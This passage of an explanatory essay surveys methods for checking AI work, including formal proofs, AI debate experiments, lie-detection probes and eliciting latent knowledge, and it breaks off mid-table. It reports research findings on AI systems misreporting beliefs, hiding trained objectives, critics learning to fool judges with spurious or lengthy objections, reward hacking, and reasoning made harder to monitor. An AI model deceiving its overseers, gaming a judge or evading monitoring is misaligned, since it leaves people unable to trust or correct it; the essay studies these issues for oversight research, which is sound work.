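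The release is also a poor guide to how reliable the model is. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how often the model claims a proof that turns out to be wrong.

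Proof checking also doesn't show whether a result is new. All of the August results had Lean proofs, but Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

OpenAI changed its approach again for three results it announced on 26 October. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the argument with a Lean version at the request of the three specialists who will check it, two of whom proposed the hypothesis in 1999. A 1,147-page proof in theoretical physics remains private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times. Outsiders can therefore examine the disproof, but can only decide how far to trust the company and the committee on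 the physics result.

More of the manuscripts may get Lean proofs, since OpenAI has promised to add them. For the Navier–Stokes result, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find a solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. If other results are similar, formalising a proof may take an AI system much less time than finding it. Someone will still have to check what each formal statement means.

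### From proofs to programs

Software developers can divide the work in a similar way. A person writes or approves a *specification*, a precise account of what the program must do, and a machine checks the program against it. Ordinary tests check a program on some inputs, but a formal proof can cover every input the specification allows. The person needs to understand only the specification, which may be a page long even if the program is thousands of lines.

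The manager could do this with a program that makes the school timetable. Her first specification might be that no teacher or room has two classes at once. A program that always printed an empty timetable would pass, so she adds that each of the sixty classes must appear exactly once. A program could still schedule a class at three in the morning, so she adds that all classes must fall within the school's opening hours.

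At each stage, she improved the specification by imagining a useless program that would satisfy it. She could also ask an AI system to invent such programs, much as the sneaky prover invents wrong solutions. She can recognise that an empty timetable is useless without knowing how to program. But she has to know what the school needs, and she may forget something that everyone there takes for granted.

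*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes something similar for large projects where AI agents write more code than people can read. People would approve the project's decisions and its contracts, which specify what each part of the software must provide to the others. Machines would check every change against these decisions and contracts. Many of the decisions aren't recorded in the code or the tests. For example, the code may limit a program to three attempts at sending a payment without recording why.

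Gholinejad uses a simple model to show why reading the code won't be enough. Suppose agents make *r* changes a day, each change relies on *k* facts about the project, and each fact has a probability *s* of being out of date. People review a share *ρ* of the changes and catch a fraction *d* of the ones that rely on outdated facts. The number that get through each day is

*r* × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ] × (1 − *ρd*).

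If 5% of facts are outdated and each change relies on five facts, about 23% of changes rely on at least one outdated fact. Suppose reviewers can read 50 changes a day and catch 80% of the faulty ones they read. When the agents make 50 changes a day, about two faulty changes get through. When they make 500, the reviewers can read only a tenth of them, and about 104 faulty changes get through. A tenfold increase in output lets through about 46 times as many. If an automatic check examined all 500 changes and caught 90% of the faulty ones, about 11 would get through.

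The numbers only illustrate the model, and a change that relies on an outdated fact may still turn out fine. Gholinejad hasn't measured whether his system, which works this way, reduces errors. The automatic check also needs an up-to-date record to check against. He found that nearly half of 452 popular software projects had a file of instructions for AI coding agents. In a typical file that referred to locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations didn't exist. Some of these incorrect references may be harmless, but they suggest people often let such records go out of date.

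### Where nobody can write the specification

Most of the work people delegate has no specification that covers everything they care about. Often a machine could check part of it.

| Work | What a machine could check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | Every step of the formal proof | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Payroll program | That it applies the tax formula correctly to every salary | Whether the formula matches the law |
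| Structural analysis | The arithmetic, and that the forces balance at every joint | Whether the drawings match the roof, and whether the method suits it |
| Medical advice | That the doses are within published limits | What is wrong with the patient, and which risks the patient would accept |
| Legal memorandum | That the cases exist and the quotations are accurate | Whether a court would accept the argument |
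| Policy proposal | That the budget adds up | What the policy will do, and whether that is worth the cost |

In medicine, law and policy, the part a machine could check is often the least important. A prescription can be within every published limit and still treat the wrong disease. Making the patient better is a reasonable goal, but a machine can't check whether a prescription will achieve it before the patient takes the drug.

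Some expertise is also hard to put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain how. An experienced engineer may feel that a joint looks wrong before working out why, and nobody can write a specification for that judgement.

The manager's structural analysis is in between. System A could separate its assumptions from its calculations. The manager could then have a computer check the calculations and pay an engineer to review the assumptions, which might fit on one page. That should cost much less than a full review. The engineer would also need to look for anything missing from the page, such as the duct.

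## Debate and criticism between AI systems

The manager could ask System B to do some of the engineer's work by finding errors in System A's analysis. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei formalized this idea as *debate*. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The system that convinces the judge wins, so each gains by exposing false steps in the other's argument. A client can hold a debate about a single answer, or a developer can use the verdicts as rewards in training.

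The persuasion experiments gave good reason to doubt that the winner of an argument knows more than the loser. Debate is supposed to avoid this problem by narrowing the argument until the judge can check the disputed point.

### Narrowing an argument to one claim

Suppose System A claims that the strengthened roof will hold, and System B earns a reward if the manager rejects that claim. System B attacks the calculation for the ninth truss. In response, System A lists the force in each of the truss's steel members and the most that each can carry. System B accepts all of these figures except those for one diagonal, which it claims is no longer there. System A cites the 1974 drawing, which shows the diagonal. System B replies that the drawing is older than the duct, and that one of the manager's photographs shows the duct running where the diagonal should be. The manager still can't judge the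 twenty pages, but she can climb into the roof space and check whether the diagonal is there.

She can reject the analysis if the diagonal is missing, but if she finds it, she has learned only that one objection fails. To accept the analysis, she has to assume that System B attacked the weakest point it could find and would have found any serious mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software. A dispute about a large change to a program narrows to one function, then to one step within it, and finally to which version of a software library the company has installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

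In principle, a debate can very quickly narrow a long argument to a single disputed step. If an argument has a million steps, System A can split it in half and assert that both halves are correct. System B disputes the half that appears to contain a mistake, System A splits that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and concludes that very few human judgments may be enough even for complex tasks.

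### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this as the method's central theoretical insight in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. The assumption is plausible because a liar has to keep a false story consistent, while an opponent only needs to find one inconsistency. For example, if System A insists that the diagonal is still there, it also has to explain away the photograph.

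But a refutation works only if the judge recognises it. System B might correctly point out that System A used the wrong formula for drifting snow, and the manager judging the debate might not understand the point. System B can also invent a flaw in a sound analysis, which System A then has to refute.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested how easily rhetoric sways the judge of a debate. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most, they rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or early claims meant to influence how the judge interpreted the rest. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story, and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

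The rewriting moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. With a shift of that size, a judge who would normally believe the honest side 70% of the time would believe it about 61% of the time when only the liar used such tricks. The study was too small to show which of the four tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so a random sample of rewritten debates would probably have shown a smaller effect. But a system that had trained for thousands of debates might have found much more effective tricks.

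### Arguments too large to refute

Sometimes the opponent can detect that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They credit it to 2020 work by Barnes, where such arguments arose unplanned.

The standard example uses a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. System A falsely claims that the number is prime. System B can run a quick test showing that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. System A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but System B can't tell which. If System B challenges a claim that is true, System A wins. System A doesn't need to know the factors to do this.

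In this example, the judge could run the quick test. The problem is more serious when the judge can't check the opponent's reason for doubt. System A might split its snow calculation into thousands of small steps that all look reasonable. System B might have evidence from similar roofs that the total is much too low, but be unable to identify the wrong step. The judge couldn't distinguish System B from a system that objected without grounds.

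An earlier proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem by making the debater write out its whole argument in a form that people could check. For the roof, the debater would have to explain every step in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This requires most of the work that narrowing the argument would save.

### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer proposal, one system, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to give the probability that each is true, including how likely they are to be true together, rather than find the false one. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and argues that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The two systems repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

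In the last round, the prover gains or loses the difference between the estimator's probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the analysis rests on ten claims of which exactly one is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still maintain that the analysis as a whole is wrong, because it expects one of the ten to fail. If the prover picks a claim at random and argues that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. Its average gain is

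0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover no longer benefits from hiding the mistake where nobody can find it. If all ten claims were true, the prover would gain 0.1 every time, so an honest prover can still win against an estimator that gives true claims too low a probability. The full method has several rounds with increasing rewards, so the final round, which a person judges, counts most.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate between a prover and an estimator works under several conditions. An honest prover must know whether each smaller claim it relies on is true. The estimator must also have more computing power than the prover. In the proof, the computing power the estimator needs rises more than eightfold with each additional claim in a step, so a step can contain only a few claims.

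The most restrictive condition is *stability*, which requires that small errors about the parts not have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that these errors change the conclusion must be at most *ρ* × *ε*, for some fairly small number *ρ*. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, *ρ* is 4 for the claim that most studies do. If a roof is safe only when all fourteen trusses are sound, *ρ* is 14, because fourteen small chances of failure can add up.

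The proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of times it splits a claim. With two splits, that is 1/64 when *ρ* is 4 and about 1/2,700 when *ρ* is 14. An estimator can therefore defeat a correct but delicate argument by doubting each part slightly. The method rejects such arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both is safer. It seems poorly suited to a structural analysis in which every joint has to hold, but would work better if System A could add independent evidence, such as a load test.

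These are mathematical guarantees and don't show that real systems would learn to behave this way. They also assume that the person's final judgment is right. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

### Missing information or missing expertise

How well a debate experiment applies to the manager depends partly on why the judge needed the debaters. In an *information gap*, the debaters have facts or documents that the judge hasn't seen. In an *expertise gap*, the judge can see everything relevant but doesn't have the skill to assess it. If the manager doesn't have a copy of the building code, System B can close the gap by quoting the right clause. A quotation won't help much if she has the code but can't tell whether the clause applies to a roof from 1974.

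The best-known positive result comes from a 2024 study in which Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about long stories that the models could read and the judges couldn't. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which software had checked against the text. Human judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with a baseline of 60% without the debate or the story. Much of this gain may have come from showing judges the passages they needed.

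*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of gap on nine sets of questions, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate helped the judge when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, though not as much as reading the article would have. When the judge could see the same material, as in mathematics, coding and science questions, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

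On all nine sets, debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. But Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because they made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. A real system that is usually right is much harder to beat, and people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments often failed to do so.

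In other cases, the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges in consultancy were then as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. Judges in debate accepted fewer wrong answers, but also slightly fewer right ones.

### Debating COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy for people who already had strong opinions. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. The AI systems had reference sources to cite, so the gap between them and the participants was mainly one of information. There were 448 sessions of each method.

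Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final ten-point difference came mostly from people with mainstream views, who were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

Debate seems to have helped largely by protecting people who were right to begin with. When a consultant argued for a false answer, people who had started with the true one kept it only 49% of the time. In a debate, an opponent would have challenged the consultant's argument.

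The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a 4–10% advantage for debate with human judges across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. But Rahman and colleagues' longer account mentions only AI judges for the climate claims, so the COVID-19 result is the safer guide to how people would do.

### When the judge lacks the skill

Researchers at New York University tried to create a large expertise gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge questions about code. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right. They could search the web, and they either watched two AI systems debate or questioned a single system, a format called consultancy. Each of the two pilots had five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies.

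The researchers then dropped the project in that form because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for false answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes on harder ones, whether they were defending the right answer or the wrong one. Judges with a single consultant did well, so debate had little deception to overcome. The researchers didn't regard this as evidence against debate, since they had never managed to produce the kind of deception debate was supposed to prevent.

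*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided making any system defend an answer it thought was wrong. One copy of a model wrote and defended an answer to a programming contest problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged the answer. The judge could see the whole problem, so the gap between it and the stronger model was one of expertise, though both were AI models.

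The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score weights the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last two columns show how often the judge did some of its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debating model and judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
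|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Being better at checking answers than at producing them wasn't enough to make a model a useful critic, since this was true of every debating model.

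Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe one case where debate succeeded and one where it failed. In the first, a program had to arrange a given number of points in a branching diagram. Each point was assigned a count of itself and every point below it, and the counts had to add up to a requested total. With three points the smallest possible total is 5, from one point at the top (3) and two below it (1 each), but the program would have accepted a request for 3. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample cases and a trivial one, then approved the program. When the critic pointed out the impossible request, the judge worked through it and rejected the program.

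In the other case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when the input was zero. The judge wrote out what looked like a careful check, but included a special rule for zero that wasn't in the program, and then confidently rejected the objection.

System B would almost certainly meet the condition that the critic be better than the judge, because even a mediocre critic should know more about trusses than the manager does. But she would have trouble checking its claims. She can look for a diagonal that System B says is missing, but if it says the bottom chord will buckle, she can only decide whether to believe it, which means judging the source again. She could tell System B to raise objections that she can test by looking, measuring or reading a document, but this would steer it away from some of the most serious ones.

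Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs where the critic helped, further rounds left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. A client who wants a single answer checked may only need to get one criticism and test it. Elasky and colleagues suggest first using a small set of problems with known answers to check whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They tested only five pairs, all on tasks where a computer could mark the answers. When they gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge simpler instructions, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

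### Can people do it without a hidden text?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people without giving the debaters a hidden text. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then chose again.

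Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, which may be too strong. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would produce, so its score would have risen by almost nine points if debate had only confused people into guessing. The groups also ended only about nine points apart, which could easily be chance with roughly a hundred people in each.

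The questions also may not have required much expertise. Someone who wrongly believes that supersonic airliners never existed lacks a fact they could look up. But the manager wouldn't know what to do with the facts about the bottom chords even if she had them.

Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising. When the researchers grouped judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. If the manager holds a debate, she could ask several colleagues to read it separately and vote before discussing it.

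Results with AI judges depended on the model. When no beliefs had been planted, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been chance. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper AI ones therefore can't assume that debate will help the AI judges.

### Training with a critic

Experiments so far have used debate to judge finished answers, but its proponents mainly want to use it in training. A system trained on a judge's approval could learn to make its mistakes harder to catch, and a critic that points out those mistakes might prevent this.

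In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training on difficult mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini model to convince a weaker Gemini model, the judge, that its solutions were correct. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions eventually fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and received more reward as a critic when the judge rejected them. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer.

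The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which is probably the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote at great length and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words, which solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake. They expect critics to learn such tricks unless developers restrict them. They also report that Wells and colleagues, in a similar experiment the same year, saw accuracy improve while the critic learned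 to fool the judge with spurious objections.

### Letting the systems concede

In an ordinary debate, a system has to keep defending its answer even after seeing a good reason to change it. Jiang and colleagues let the systems concede. Two AI advisers that disagreed looked for the specific premise or step that divided them, called the *crux*, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker AI model then gave the final verdict. This judge could see the expert-level questions in full, so it again lacked expertise rather than information.

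The judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. At least one adviser started with the right answer to each question, so the judge of the standard debates did no better than choosing between the two answers at random.

Much of the improvement probably comes from giving the judge less to decide. If the advisers agree, the judge usually accepts their answer, so its accuracy depends mainly on theirs. If both give the same wrong answer, the judge is unlikely to notice. The manager would have the same problem with System A and System B, which make many of the same mistakes.

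Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, and expect their method to be about as vulnerable as debate if one is dishonest. The manager can use a crux to find the claim most worth checking, such as whether the diagonal is still there. But if the two systems end up agreeing, she needs some reason to think they are reporting what they believe before she can rely on their agreement.

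## Testing whether a system reports what it believes

When System A and System B agree that the roof will hold, both may have made the same mistake, or one may have worked out that the roof is too weak and reported something else. The manager can't rule out a shared mistake without knowing engineering. She may have a better chance of detecting misreporting, because that means comparing what a system reports with what it believes, which she can sometimes do without knowing which answer is right.

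Researchers who write about what a system "believes" usually mean only that the system has some information and uses it when there is no incentive to hide it.

### Honest mistakes and misreporting

A case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it then gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. If the model gets the question wrong however anyone asks it, the study counts the answer as an honest mistake.

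The manager can make the same kind of comparison. Suppose she asks System A about the joint above the north door in ten new conversations, and nine times it answers that the joint is too weak. She then asks it ten times through a panel company's app, and nine times it answers that the joint is strong enough. She still doesn't know which answer is right, but unless the app gave the system different facts about the roof, something other than the roof changed the answer.

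The manager could also paste System A's analysis into a new conversation with System A, describe it as a contractor's, and ask whether it is correct. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests a version of this on Chinese models that censor certain subjects, asking each model to judge its own reply as if another model had written it.

Neither comparison helps if the system gives the same false answer everywhere.

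### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this harder problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond with plans too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans produce a good video because a thief has put a picture in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the thief will tamper with the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the system to report this.

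The obvious method is to add a part that answers questions, called the *reporter*, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people mark the answer? |
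|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | No | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where people can't supply the right answer to train on, so training doesn't favour the honest one. If the people marking the answers make a mistake, training slightly favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake.

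Christiano and colleagues leave open whether training would produce the human simulator. The direct translator might be the more natural result, since the system has already worked out what happened. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and they couldn't show that this training would. They also considered adding more cameras, which would help for a while, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them.

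In the manager's case, engineers have trained the system by marking its answers about roofs. The system might report what the roof will do, or it might report what an engineer who read its analysis would conclude. The manager would see the same answers either way on every roof the engineers could judge correctly.

### Reading a belief from the inside

Researchers can look inside a system instead of relying on what it reports. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small formula, usually a weighted sum, that turns these numbers into a probability that a statement is true or that a reply is a lie. Researchers set the weights using examples with known answers, then test the probe on other examples, ideally harder ones. The manager couldn't do this herself because companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide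 the activations. The developer or an outside auditor would have to do it for her.

A probe can fail in the same way as the reporter. In most training examples, the true statement is also the one people expect to hear, so the probe may learn to detect either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates the two by telling a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a false statement becomes the expected one. Probes trained on one kind of true and false statement worked on four other kinds, but they did poorly on this test and on sycophantic lies, which the manager has most reason to worry about.

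Other probes are trained on replies that a model gave after being told to be honest or to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds that such probes don't consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers. The probes could distinguish the two instructions even when the replies didn't state an answer, so they had probably learned to detect the instruction.

### Searching for consistency

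Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's beliefs without any known answers. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers turn each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. They then look for a probe whose probabilities for the two, *p*₊ and *p*₋, make this quantity as small as possible on average:

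(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

A probe that assigns 0.9 to "the joint will hold" and 0.1 to "the joint will not hold" scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. A probe that assigns 0.5 to both statements scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and one that assigns 0.9 to both scores 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

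The method was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on known answers. The models were also tested after being shown questions with wrong answers, to try to mislead them. This had little effect on most models, but one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the model's activations still held the right answers when it was giving wrong ones.

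The main objection is that other properties besides truth also reverse when a statement is negated. A probe that gave 1 to every "yes" statement and 0 to every "no" statement would get a perfect score of 0 and reveal nothing about joints. Burns and colleagues adjust the activations to remove that difference, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either. It could be whether an engineer would agree with the statement. An engineer who accepts a statement will normally reject its negation, so the human simulator passes the consistency test as easily as the direct translator.

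### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-strong* training allows for mistakes by the people marking the answers. A developer trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hopes the model will do better than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) argues that this could work because the strong model should already understand the task, so the labels only have to draw out that understanding. If it does work, the model should disagree with the labels when they are wrong.

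Whether a student model learns to report the truth or copy its supervisor's mistakes probably depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 joints and gets 850 right. If the 150 mistakes are random, the student can match them only by memorising each one, and it may learn the truth about joints first. But if all 150 come from ignoring drifted snow, the student can learn to ignore drifted snow too. It would then match all 1,000 labels, while a student that reported the truth would match only 850, so ordinary training would favour the student that copied the mistakes.

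Theoretical work supports part of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and from what the training rewards. The supervisor has to do well on new cases, and the developer has to stop training before the student starts copying the supervisor's mistakes. A developer who can't recognise those mistakes will struggle to know when to stop.

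### Catching models trained to lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that they know is lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue that many earlier tests didn't have one. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just be repeating a learned response.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and checked that each one used what it was hiding. One model had a secret belief that the user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

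They tested four detectors. Two were probes, one of which read the activations as the model answered "did you lie?". A third used the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions. The fourth was another AI model that read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The scores average the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

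| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The AI model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. But Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this detector a large advantage. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although these detectors may be useful alongside other checks.

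Cooney and colleagues also corrected a 2025 result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Fixing an error in how the code set the threshold lowered the share caught to 73.2%. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, a detector with these rates would catch about 73 lies, miss 27, and wrongly flag 99 honest answers, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

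### Written reasoning and confessions

A novice reading a system's chain of thought may spot misreporting more easily than an engineering mistake. The manager can't judge a calculation about drifted snow, but she would understand a line like "the chord is overloaded, but the client wants approval". This works only if the system writes such things down and the developer lets her or an auditor see them.

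OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, a finding based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried mainly that other companies would take Astra's design approach further, until people couldn't read their models' reasoning at all.

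Developers can also train a system to admit what it would otherwise hide. In *self-report fine-tuning*, researchers train a model to admit simple factual mistakes, using a few hundred school-level questions, then ask it about something more serious, such as a hidden objective they have given it. Models with this training revealed their objectives almost every time, even when told to keep them secret, while models without it almost never did.

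That result is impressive for such simple training, but those models had an objective they could easily put into words. Cooney and colleagues think a developer could probably produce a model that has a bad goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it. For example, if training had rewarded System A for approving roofs, it might have picked up a habit of choosing the more favourable snow figure, and it could sincerely answer no if asked whether it had done anything wrong.

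### Does it know how sure to be?

A system can also misreport how uncertain it is. It is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The manager can check this without knowing any engineering, as long as it eventually becomes clear which answers were right, as it does when a roof sags.

The *Brier score* is a standard measure. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose System A gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right:

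(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33

If it had stated 60% each time, it would have scored (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. Stating 50% every time always scores 0.25, so it did worse by stating 90% than it would have by claiming to know nothing.

The score also rewards honesty. If a system really has a chance *q* of being right and states *p*, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

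The system's stated probability doesn't affect the last term, so the system scores best by setting *p* equal to *q*. A developer who knows the correct answers could use the score to train a system to report its uncertainty accurately. Training on human approval may do the opposite, since raters may prefer answers that sound certain.

The manager can't tell from calibration alone which answers to doubt. A system that states 60% confidence in all ten answers and gets six right is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't know which four to send to the engineer. Another system might state 100% confidence in five answers and get them all right, and state 20% in the other five and get one right. It is also calibrated, but it scores 0.08 instead of 0.24 because it separates the safe answers from the doubtful ones.

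### How calibrated are current systems?

The best models do fairly well on general questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, arithmetic and questions that only someone who had been there could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Guessing with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

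Specialist questions are harder. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, both before and after reviewers corrected faulty questions and answers. The calibration error it reports is roughly the typical gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
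|---|---|---|---|---|
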